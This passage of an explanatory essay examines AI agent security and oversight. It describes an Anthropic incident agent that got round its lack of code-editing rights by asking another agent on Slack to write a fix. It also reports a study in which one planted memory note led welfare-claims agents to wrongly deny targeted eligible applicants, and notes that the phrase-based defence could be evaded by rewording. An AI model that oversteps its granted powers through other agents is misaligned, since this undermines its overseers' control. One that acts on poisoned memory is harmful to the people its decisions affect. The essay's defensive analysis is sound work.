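Clinton's main example shows both the strength and the weakness of limiting damage. Anthropic built an agent to help with technical emergencies. It could read production logs, use the company's Slack and draft documents, but could not edit code. In November 2025, Anthropic switched the agent's model from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived, and asked another agent on Slack to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

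The limits held in that the agent could not change production alone. But it turned out that the agent could use Slack to get help from another agent that could write code, which nobody seems to have counted among its powers. Clinton also classified the first agent's untrusted input as "none" because the logs and Slack messages were internal. But production logs often record text that outsiders send, such as a web address or the contents of a failed request, so a stranger may be able to write in them without breaking in.

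Limits on access help least when the harmful action is part of the agent's job. Hossain and colleagues built a simulated agent that approves or denies welfare claims. After ten claims, they added one false note to its memory, stating that low-income applicants from one region should be denied. The agent then used the access it already had to wrongly deny every eligible applicant the note targeted, whether it ran on a small open model, GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5.

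The harm can also be hard to see in the overall results. With a more complicated eligibility rule, the researchers measured the following.

| Model | Overall accuracy, before and after the note | Eligible applicants in the region denied, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100%, 92.5% | 0%, 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5%, 90% | 25%, 87.5% |

These percentages are based on only 80 claims per condition, and probably on about eight eligible applicants in the region. Still, an office that monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss a drop from 92.5 to 90 percent.

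The researchers' memory check removed the effect completely for every model except GPT-4o-mini, where one in six targeted decisions remained wrong. It took at most about 0.02 milliseconds per entry, so computing time cannot explain why the frameworks lack such a check. But it was fast because it searched for known phrases, including ones that deny benefits to a particular group. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could reword the note to get past it, and that a check based on the text's meaning would be slower and could fail in other ways.

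The builders' case is therefore strongest for agents that read nothing from strangers and take only actions that people can undo. It is weaker for the invoice agent, which reads public issues and can delete an archive, and weaker still for an agent whose ordinary decisions affect people who cannot see how it decides.

### Where practice has moved

Industry advice now goes well beyond approval prompts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends hard limits outside the model's reasoning and warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". In some respects, OpenAI applies stricter rules to its own staff than to customers. The staff settings in *Running Codex safely* require the sandbox and turn on automatic review, both of which customers can choose to do without.

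In May 2026, Anthropic published *Zero Trust for AI agents*, a guide for firms that want to go further. The guide explains that zero trust means verifying everything and assuming that an intruder is already inside. It calls for cryptographic identities, permissions for each task and protected memory, in three tiers called Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium, which sells access controls, praises the guide in *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) for stating which measures are basic and which suit only the most sensitive systems.

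The guide is based partly on government guidance. According to ForkLog, it refers to NIST's 2020 publication on zero trust and to implementation guidelines that the US National Security Agency began releasing in 2026. A critic objects in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* that a paper with no named authors or sources is really an advertisement. This objection is a reason to look for independent evidence that the measures work, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

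Anthropic's products do not yet fully follow this advice. The guide calls for limiting permissions to the task, but a month after it was published, Claude Code's optional sandbox still let commands read credential files by default. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, comes closer in its remote sessions, which keep tokens outside the sandbox and let the agent reach only approved network addresses.

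Most of these changes limit what agents can do, and fewer check what agents read. Auto mode includes a probe that scans tool results for attempts to take over the agent and adds a warning when it finds one. The probe might catch a customer's instruction to delete the archive, but it would be unlikely to flag the customer's false statement that the archive holds only test invoices, because that statement contains no instruction.
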